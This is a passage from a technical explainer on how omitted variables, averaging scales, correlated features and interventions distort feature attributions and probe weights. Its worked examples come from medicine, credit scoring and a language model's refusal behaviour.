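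People also use attribution methods to explain models fitted to recorded outcomes, such as a credit-scoring model or a surrogate (a simple stand-in for a larger network). These models can omit a cause of the outcome. In the refusal example, the probe that used only the harm feature had a weight of 0.61 instead of 1. An accurate attribution of that probe's log-odds would give harm 61% of the credit it should get when the instructions stay fixed, because an attribution that describes the probe correctly also repeats the probe's error about the network.

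### The order of averaging

Many attribution methods hide some features for part of the calculation and average over the values those features could have. The remaining features' scores shrink or keep their size depending on what the method averages.

Suppose a request is either harmful or harmless and the instructions are either strict or lenient, with all four combinations equally common. The network's log-odds of refusal are −3, plus 2 if the request is harmful, plus 3 if the instructions are strict.

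| | Harmless request | Harmful request | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, lenient instructions | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Log-odds, strict instructions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the log-odds | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Probability, lenient instructions | 4.7% | 26.9% | 22.2 points |
| Probability, strict instructions | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| Average of the probabilities | 27.4% | 57.5% | 30.1 points |
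| Log-odds of the average probability | −0.98 | 0.30 | 1.28 |

If we hide the instructions and average the log-odds, the effect of harm stays at 2. If we average the probabilities and then convert them to log-odds, the effect falls to 1.28, which is also the coefficient in a logistic regression on harm alone. On the probability scale, hiding the instructions doesn't change the average effect, because the average of the two effects equals the difference between the two averages.

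Averaging the log-odds can misstate how often the network refuses. An average of −1.5 corresponds to a probability of 18%, but the network refuses 27% of harmless requests. Averaging before converting to probabilities corresponds to the conditional effect, and converting first corresponds to the marginal effect. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) explains this distinction for medical treatments.

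### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, we reveal the features of an input one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

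In the example, a harmful request gets the following credit for being harmful:

| What the calculation averages | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities, then converted to log-odds | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Probabilities | 17 points | 13 points |

The credit in the first row is 1, not 2, because the comparison is with an average request, and half of all requests are harmful. The second row shows shrinkage even though the model being explained omits nothing. This shrinkage comes from the steps of the calculation that hide a feature.

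Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, deliberately choose the second row's order to find out how much information an item in a credit record adds about default. They point out that log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. Shapley values of a model's log-odds output use the first row's order and avoid this shrinkage.

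Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive formulas for two unrelated, normally distributed features. When the calculation averages probabilities over a hidden feature that contributes a variance of v to the log-odds, the slope of the known feature shrinks by about

1/√(1 + v/2.55).

This is Cramer's rescaling factor with 2.55 in place of 3.29. The smaller number comes from matching the steepness of the logistic curve at its centre instead of the variance of the noise. It also fits Mood's simulation better. For the three strengths of omitted cause, her estimates were 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61. The factor gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.62 with 2.55, and 0.96, 0.88 and 0.67 with 3.29.

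Whether Shapley values explain the log-odds or the probability can change which features get credit and how they rank. If most outcomes are "yes", a feature at its average value gets no credit for the log-odds but positive credit for the probability, because learning its value removes some uncertainty. Kumar and Chandran also find cases in which the most important feature differs between the two outputs, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows such a change in a fitted model. Anyone comparing Shapley values from two studies therefore has to check that both explain the same output.

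### Local surrogates

To explain a single prediction, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear regression to those outputs as a surrogate for the model. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the regression, and its coefficients are the attribution scores.

LIME usually fits a linear regression to the model's probability, which is continuous. If LIME alters the features independently, leaving one of them out of the regression does not shrink the coefficients of the others. The coefficients would shrink if someone instead fitted a logistic surrogate to the model's yes-or-no decisions and kept only a few features.

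LIME's coefficients can also be too small because of one of the method's settings. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that, for a linear model, the coefficients are on average proportional to the model's slopes, but that changing this setting can make important features disappear from the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that features the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

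### What to fill in for a hidden feature

A Shapley calculation hides some features and has to fill in values for them. Interventional Shapley values take these from all cases, while observational Shapley values take them only from cases with the same values for the known features. The two methods agree when the features are independent but can differ greatly when they are not.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are both 0 or both 1, equally often. The model's output is the first feature. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Observational values give each feature 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to know the output. Interventional values give the first feature the full 0.5 and the second 0.

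Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional values are the right ones for explaining a model. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real-world quantities behind those inputs affect one another. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others as they were. The designers of the popular SHAP software had aimed for observational values and used the interventional calculation as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was better.

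Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. Their linear model included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional values gave BMI no credit. Because BMI is correlated with the other features, observational values gave it some credit and gave those features less.

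A feature that was never an input to the model can receive credit. The model is the same in both calculations and the credit only moves between correlated features, so this is not attenuation.

Chen and colleagues prefer interventional values for a rejected loan applicant. They fitted a logistic regression to data from a lending site and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values than by observational ones. They prefer observational values for finding causes in data. In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, ranking by observational values placed more of the 40 near the top. That test used a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest. With a different penalty, the model itself spread weight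 over correlated genes.

Neither version shows the process that produced the data. *FADO* (2026) points out that if one feature causes another, filling them in separately can create pairs of values that would never occur, even under an intervention. Observational values avoid these pairs, but they explain what the model predicts for typical cases, not what would happen if someone changed a feature.

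Attributions also depend on the comparison group, even when the model and the input stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated loan applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributes most to the bad score when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but credit use contributes most when the comparison is with those who had a more similar payment history.

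### Bounds that allow for missing variables

A single attribution also depends on which model the analyst fit. When features are correlated, several models may predict equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging attribution scores across at least 25 retrained models makes ranking reversals rare, but it takes more computation and leaves interchangeable features tied.

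Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) also cover missing variables in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. Their method, UNIVERSE, gives a range for a feature's importance instead of a single score. In their experiments, importance is the increase in prediction error from breaking the feature's connection to the outcome, for example by shuffling its values among the cases.

Suppose the instructions are missing from a dataset of refusals. There is one best way to predict refusal from the request when the instructions are strict, and another when they are lenient. The analyst cannot fit these two sub-models, because she does not know which prompts had which instructions. Instead she proceeds as follows:

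1. She assumes that each sub-model, applied to all the prompts, would have an error of at most ε.
2. She collects every model of a chosen type whose error is at most ε, plus a margin for sampling error and for any penalty on complex models. With high probability, both sub-models are in this collection.
3. She finds the lowest and highest importance of the feature across the collection, and widens this range for sampling error in the importance itself.
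4. She widens it again by τ, a limit on how much the feature's importance in a sub-model can differ between the prompts that the sub-model describes and the other prompts.

The crucial assumption is the one about leftover error, ε. Choosing a small ε assumes that the data already contain most of the relevant information. The earlier refusal example shows how hard this assumption can be to meet. Under strict instructions, the network refuses 88% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, so predicting a refusal every time is as good as any other rule. Across all prompts, that prediction is wrong 58% of the time. An ε of 0.58 would allow models that do worse than a coin toss, and the range would be nearly useless. The bounds are therefore least informative when the omitted cause is strong, which is also when attenuation is greatest.

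Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets with artificial labels. They split each dataset in two, labelled each half by a different rule and hid which half a case belonged to. The ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, which was the target. But they supplied the correct ε and τ, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

They then applied the method to credit records of 10,459 people. The percentage of a person's accounts that carried a balance was clearly important for predicting default when it was the only variable in the analysis. As they added more variables, the range of its estimated importance came to include zero. A risk score bought from outside agencies remained important after they had added the other recorded variables.

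Even that score might be replaceable by an unrecorded variable, such as income, that provides the same information. The best model had an error rate of 29%, but if the analyst allows sub-models with an error rate of 32%, the collection includes a model that does not depend on the score, even with τ set to zero.

In the credit example, adding variables removed a feature's importance, whereas reversing attenuation would have increased it. The new variables probably overlapped with the old one, so the model no longer relied on it. The two measures also differ, since a coefficient describes a change in log-odds, while shuffling measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. We cannot tell whether a feature's score is too high or too low just from knowing that an analysis lacks some variables.

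UNIVERSE requires searching all the near-optimal models, which takes a lot of computation. The main experiments used decision trees with at most three levels and eight features. Donnelly and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### Credit for variables that only cancel noise

Including a variable can also cause problems if it is a suppressor, which only cancels noise in another variable. Wilming and colleagues worked out that Haufe's pattern gives a suppressor zero importance, but that gradients, shuffling and partial dependence plots (which show the average output at each value of a feature) all make it look important whenever its noise is correlated with that of the informative feature.

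Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) checked this on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The class affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, while a distracting signal affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the distracting signal from the upper-left corner. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths, trained logistic regressions on them and applied a range of attribution methods.

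LIME, SHAP, shuffling and several methods designed for neural networks all gave substantial importance to the upper-right corner. Some gave it more importance than they gave the lower-left corner, which contained only the signal and noise. For LIME and shuffling, the median AUROC for distinguishing informative from uninformative pixels levelled off at about 0.6, not far above chance. Methods based on the pattern came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

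It is debatable whether these scores are wrong. The classifier does use the upper-right corner, so a method that explains the classifier should give it credit. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) reply in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people want more from these scores than an explanation of the model's function. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor, or that the model is faulty, and both conclusions would be wrong. *Feature salience* (2026) raises the same problem for a watermark in an image, where a high score does not show whether the model uses the watermark as a shortcut to the answer or only to remove noise.

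The objection is weaker when the aim is to explain a network's own behaviour, because a suppressor can be a real cause of refusal. A method that gave the suppressor a score of zero would miss a way to change the network's answer.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts with a local surrogate such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real training examples near the input. This converts the filter to a pattern separately around each input. In a test with three features, the label depended on an interaction between two signals, and the third feature contained only noise. LIME and gradients gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did better than the other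 methods on a benchmark of artificial images with suppressors.

The correction needs representative training data, enough examples near each input, and a simplified description of the input that means the same thing across examples. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so an outside researcher would have to use a substitute.

### Reversed signs

A variable that cancels noise can also make a harmful factor look protective. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a simulated blood test for diabetes. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and some patients eat a larger breakfast than others before the test, regardless of whether they are ill:

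glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·(1 if diabetic, 0 if not) + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 120 means a 74% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, but only a 0.5% chance after one with 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias. Two unrelated causes become related once we know the value of something they both affect.

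If we leave carbohydrates out, the log-odds coefficient of glucose falls from 0.4 to 0.2 because, as with a concept probe, glucose alone is a noisier sign of diabetes. The fall resembles attenuation by an omitted cause, but has a different explanation, since neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in the simulation.

In the second simulation, the wrong sign is harder to spot. The model predicts diabetes from BMI, glucose and average blood sugar. A high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative. BMI's contribution is positive when the calculation reveals it first. In the other two thirds of the orders, at least one of the sugar measurements has already been revealed. A high BMI then partly explains the high sugar and makes diabetes seem less likely.

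Ordinary Shapley values compare the expected outcome with and without the feature being scored, among cases where the known features have certain values. Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, make the comparison as if someone had set those known features by intervention. If a researcher forces a patient's glucose to 120, the reading no longer contains any information about breakfast or diabetes, so it cannot create a link between them. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero, and BMI gets a positive one.

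Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features and looked at how a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. When the second feature was mainly a common effect of the first feature and the outcome, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, but intervening on it barely changed it. In real measurements of proteins in cells, the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Its cc-Shapley values were also slightly positive, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative.

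A simpler remedy is to score each feature on its own, which also avoids collider bias. But this misses features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is a "yes" when exactly one of two evenly split features is present, neither feature predicts anything alone. (Martin and Haufe use the product of two 0-or-1 features as their example, but there each feature does predict the outcome on its own.)

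cc-Shapley requires a diagram of what causes what, and assumes that the features and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes. It therefore replaces one assumption about omitted variables with another. It is also slow, since the analyst has to fit two models for each feature in each possible set of known features, and with eight features there are 128 such sets for every feature. The causal diagram also requires each variable to mean the same thing in every case. A blood test meets this condition, but a pixel in a photograph does not, and neither does the tenth token of a prompt.

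## What interventions and sensitivity bounds can recover

Causal Shapley values require a diagram of what causes what. Researchers have to guess part of this diagram for a patient's blood tests, but they already have it for a neural network, because the program that runs the network specifies how each number depends on earlier ones. They can also change any of these numbers and rerun the rest of the computation. In principle, these experiments avoid both attenuation and confounding.

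### What an intervention holds fixed

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the effect of an internal change relative to a context, which for a language model is the prompt. The total effect is the output with the change minus the output without it, on the same prompt. The change leaves the network's earlier computations the same but can alter later ones. To measure the direct effect, researchers also reset all other activations to their original values, so the change can reach the output only by the direct path.

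Suppose a researcher raises the harm feature by one unit on a prompt with strict instructions. The instructions, the language and the length of the prompt are the same in both runs, so no other cause can add noise or confound the comparison. If she reads the log-odds of refusal before the network samples an answer, she gets the conditional effect of harm for this prompt. (If later layers compute other features from harm, their response is part of its total effect.)

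To average this effect over prompts, she has to choose a scale. If one unit of harm adds 1 to the log-odds on every prompt, the average effect in log-odds is 1. In probability, the same unit adds 23 percentage points on a prompt where the log-odds start at 0, but only about 1 point where they start at 4. As with feature attributions, the estimated effect shrinks below 1 if she averages the probabilities before converting them to log-odds.

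In real networks, effects also differ between prompts for other reasons. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026) calculated the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 on two simple tasks. An effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. For one task, they measured effects in probability, so some of the variation may come from the scale alone.

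### When removing a cause changes little

McGrath and colleagues removed the output of one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model, testing it on factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, which copies information between token positions, a later attention layer often contributed more. Other parts of the network that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named this compensation the "hydra effect".

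An attention layer that adds 10 to a word's score may seem to add only 3 if other parts of the model compensate when it is removed. The 3 correctly measures the effect of the layer failing, but it understates what the layer contributes in normal operation. Nothing is missing from the analysis, so this is not attenuation by an omitted cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so researchers can't correct for it with a single factor.

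In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that researchers who remove one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. He borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, removing one rock at a time finds no cause. If a network has a main cause and a backup, researchers find the backup only after removing the main cause. Mueller recommends removing components in combination, and also activating them on prompts where they are normally inactive.

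Two causes can also seem redundant because of the scale on which their effects are measured. Suppose harm and strict instructions each add 5 to log-odds of refusal that would otherwise be zero. The network refuses 99.995% of the time with both causes, 99.3% with one and 50% with neither. When both are present, removing one lowers the probability by less than a point but halves the log-odds, so a researcher who measures log-odds would find both. Measuring log-odds doesn't help if both causes act through an intermediate feature that either one can push to its maximum.

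Mueller notes that network components usually add to each other's effects, which makes each one detectable. When he wrote, nobody had shown that large language models contain groups of components that are fully redundant while all are active, but backup components were already well documented.

### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose natural activations consist of two numbers and fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the circle. If we copy the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside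 the natural distribution.

Such an edit is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real prompts, and the output may then change as the researcher predicted even though the network doesn't normally work that way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four language models to identify such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. One method searches for a direction in activation space that changes the answer when researchers swap the activation's value along it between prompts. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of this method's successes came mainly from hidden pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

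On the same task, the distance between an edited activation and natural ones was worse than chance at identifying successful edits that used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons back into their normal range and checking whether the answer stayed the same, but this test was unreliable for pathways that kept every neuron within its range.

The problem seems rare in unmodified models, at least in the form the test can detect. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the search avoided the main directions of variation in the activations. A direction found by optimising for the desired answer therefore warrants more suspicion than a simple swap between two natural activations.

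### Several explanations for the same data

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network that several explanations fit equally well. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we remove B, the network still gives the right output for every input, so A seems to explain the behaviour. B explains it equally well, and so do A and B together. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

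A further experiment does settle it. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that mentions only A. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which components to test this way.

Méloux and colleagues examined circuits, which are small sets of connections in a language model that are supposed to account for a behaviour. They drew new samples from the same prompts and repeated the extraction with a fast approximate method. On average, two of the circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. Some of this instability may come from the approximation or the limited number of prompts, so it doesn't prove that the explanations would remain ambiguous with unlimited data.

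### A strong correlation that an experiment overturned

Some researchers try to reduce social bias in language models by finding and removing the responsible attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In one method, they ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and label a response "unfair" if it picks a group and "fair" if it declines to. They then remove the heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

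Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested this method on a Qwen and a Llama model. Unfair responses tended to be short, so the heads might have been responding to length. Alam scored all the heads again by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.95 in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama. Four further checks also pointed to length.

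Alam then broke the link between length and fairness by changing the prompts. The same 60 questions now also appeared with a request for a detailed explanation or for a single short sentence, which produced the missing long unfair and short fair responses. Across all the prompts together, the score of the selected heads still had a correlation of −0.76 with length. Within each type of prompt, the result was different:

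| Type of prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

Alam had predicted that the heads would track length, but this experiment contradicted that. The strong overall correlation came from differences between prompt types, which alone explained 64% of the variation in the score.

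The experiment did not show that the heads represent bias either. Among the one-sentence responses, the "unfair" label coincided with naming a protected group in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule required a group's name. No further analysis of these responses can separate unfairness from naming a group, so a new experiment would have to vary them independently.

Removing the selected heads did not reduce the rate of unfair responses in any usable test. In one run the rate seemed to fall by 13 percentage points, but 31% of the responses in that run were impossible to classify. As a check, Alam removed heads selected in the same way for fair responses. In the main runs, 21 responses changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way, so the procedure could detect an effect of this size. Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work,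 and may have missed heads that a larger set would reveal.

### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because standard analyses did not correct for the large number of statistical tests, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should check for similar errors by applying their methods to a network with random weights.

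For a probe, this means training the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

(1 + k) / (1 + B).

With 100 copies, the real network has to beat at least 96 of them for a p-value below 0.05.

The test changed the conclusions about BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes on randomised copies can do well because much of the information is already in the words, and some of it survives the random layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of named places passed in the final layers, so training had improved how the network represents location.

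To test a probe that predicts refusals, researchers could keep the trained model's recorded answers and fit new probes to a randomised network's activations on the same prompts. If the new probes did as well as the original, the wording of the prompts would be enough to predict refusal, without anything the network had learned. If the original did better, that would still not show that the network uses the probed feature, or that the feature's weight is the right size.

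### Stating what a claim assumes

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should be clearer about what their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, replacing some activations may be enough to change a model's answer, but this does not show that these activations are necessary or that no others would have the same effect.

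Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to list the assumptions under which an experiment would identify a cause, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. They name three assumptions for experiments that swap activations: the chosen components include all the relevant pathways, the swap activates no dormant pathways, and the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. The hydra effect casts doubt on the first assumption, and Liu and Chen's hidden pathways cast doubt on the second.

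None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined closely had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details for these, so this is weak evidence about what the full papers contain.

### Detectors that need no causal claim

Some researchers judge interpretability by its practical results. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Neel Nanda and others, who in 2025 proposed choosing measurable tasks that represent the real goal and judging methods by their success on them. On this view, a company that uses a probe as an alarm only needs it to go off at the right times, and doesn't have to know whether the probed feature causes refusals.

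Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task. Several features may predict a behaviour equally well in the tests but make different predictions on new prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that practical benchmarks need randomised comparisons and estimates of uncertainty.

The pragmatic reply is convincing for a detector that the company keeps testing on the prompts it receives. If those prompts change, new tests can reveal a loss of accuracy without any theory of its causes. The company needs a causal claim to predict the failure, or to change the behaviour by editing the feature.

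### Causes that nobody can measure

If researchers can neither measure an omitted cause nor change the feature themselves, they can ask how strong the omitted cause would have to be to overturn their result. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2019) developed a version for linear regression, and Chernozhukov and colleagues (2024) extended such bounds to more flexible models. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give the general bound as

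|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

For the slope of a linear regression with one feature, the terms have simple meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained.
- ν is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the feature.
- C_Y is the square root of the share of this unexplained variance that the omitted variable would explain.
- C_D is √(R²/(1 − R²)), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the omitted variable explains.
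- ρ measures how closely the two relationships line up, and is 1 in the worst case.

We can try this on the earlier example in which harm and strictness have a correlation of 0.5 and the network's refusal score is f₁ + 2f₂. A linear regression of the score on harm alone gives a slope of 2, although the true effect is 1. The researcher doesn't know the true effect, but she can calculate that σ is √3 and ν is 1. The bound then depends on how strong an omitted variable she is willing to consider:

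| Share of harm's variance explained | Share of unexplained score variance explained | Largest possible bias | Range for the effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.82 to 2.18 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 1.50 to 2.50 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 to 3.00 |
| 67% | 67% | 2.00 | 0.00 to 4.00 |

In the third row, which describes strictness, the true effect of 1 is at the edge of the range. An omitted variable that was equally strong in both respects would have to explain two thirds of the variance in each column to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

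The omitted variable's relationships with harm and with the score both matter. If the researcher limited only its relationship with harm and let it explain all of the remaining variation in the score, explaining 57% of the remaining variation in harm would be enough to reduce the effect to zero. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) makes the same point about treatment studies, where considering only the omitted variable's link to the treatment tends to make results look more fragile than they are.

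The researcher still has to decide which rows are plausible. She can leave out a measured feature, such as prompt length, and calculate both shares for it. If she believes no unmeasured cause is stronger than prompt length, she can use those shares as limits. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) acknowledges that choosing particular values for such limits can itself count as an assumption.

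### Bounds for language models on new data

Lin and colleagues apply the bound to a model's average error on a new set of texts, rather than to a slope. Researchers can estimate this error from old texts by giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The estimate is biased if an omitted variable differs between the two sets and affects the error. The variable may be outside the text, such as the writer's intent, or in the text but missing from the numerical representation used for the weighting.

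Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems that it had probably seen in training and on altered versions of them. The usual adjustment overestimated its performance on the altered problems. They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound matched the actual performance. They had to assume much stronger omitted variables for alterations that changed the logic of a problem than for superficial ones.

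They also trained other models to minimise the worst-case error. Performance on new data improved when they assumed moderately strong omitted variables, but got worse when they assumed very strong ones.

A company could use the same approach to bound the average error of its refusal probe after release. It would need some test prompts of every kind that users might send, and the error would have to depend on the combination of all the causes in the same way before and after release. The bound would then cover changes in how often different instructions occur, but not changes to the model.

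### Why these bounds do not limit attenuation

If the omitted cause is unrelated to the feature, C_D is zero, and so is the linear bound on the bias. That bound is correct for a linear slope but not for a logistic weight. In the logistic refusal example, omitting an unrelated cause reduces the weight on harm from 1 to 0.61, yet a researcher who applied the linear bound would conclude that there was no error.

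The more flexible methods don't remove this difficulty, because they bound quantities that average the outcome over cases, such as the change in the refusal rate when harm rises, rather than the logistic coefficient with other causes held fixed. Leaving out an unrelated cause does not bias these quantities, so they need no correction for attenuation.

Bounds for odds ratios also need additional assumptions. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Test-Negative Design* (2024), a paper on a type of medical study, notes that a natural form of the bound may change with the number of values the unmeasured cause can take, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The paper therefore limits how much the odds ratio can differ between people for whom the cause is zero and everyone else.

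To bound attenuation alone, a researcher can assume a limit on how much the omitted causes vary. Suppose they are unrelated to harm and move the log-odds with a standard deviation of at most 2. In Mood's simulation, omitting a cause of this strength reduced a coefficient of 1 to 0.61, so the conditional weight should be at most about 1.6 times the observed one. This limit is approximate because the shrinkage also depends on the distribution of the omitted causes and on how common refusals are. If the omitted causes are related to harm, the researcher also has to allow for confounding.

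### Which method fits which meaning of "driver"

The three meanings of "driver" call for different evidence:

| Claim about the feature | Suitable method | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the behaviour | A probe tested on new prompts and against randomised networks | Whether it still predicts on other kinds of prompt |
| Changing it would have changed this answer | The same prompt run with and without an edit | Whether backups hid the effect or the edit used an unnatural pathway |
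| Changing it alters the overall rate | The same edit across a representative set of prompts, measured in probability | Whether the prompts will stay representative, as well as the doubts about the edit |

For the second claim, researchers also have to use the same random numbers for sampling in the runs with and without the edit. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and an edit adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal. The refusal rate rises to 73%. With the same random numbers, 23 of every 100 answers change to a refusal and the other 77 stay the same. If researchers draw new numbers for the second run, a different answer may have nothing to do with the edit.

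For the third claim, when the causes of interest are features of the prompt, researchers can randomise those features, as in the experiment at the AI Security Institute, instead of editing the model's internals. If they have only recorded answers to natural prompts, they can estimate the average change in probability and use a sensitivity bound to allow for confounding.
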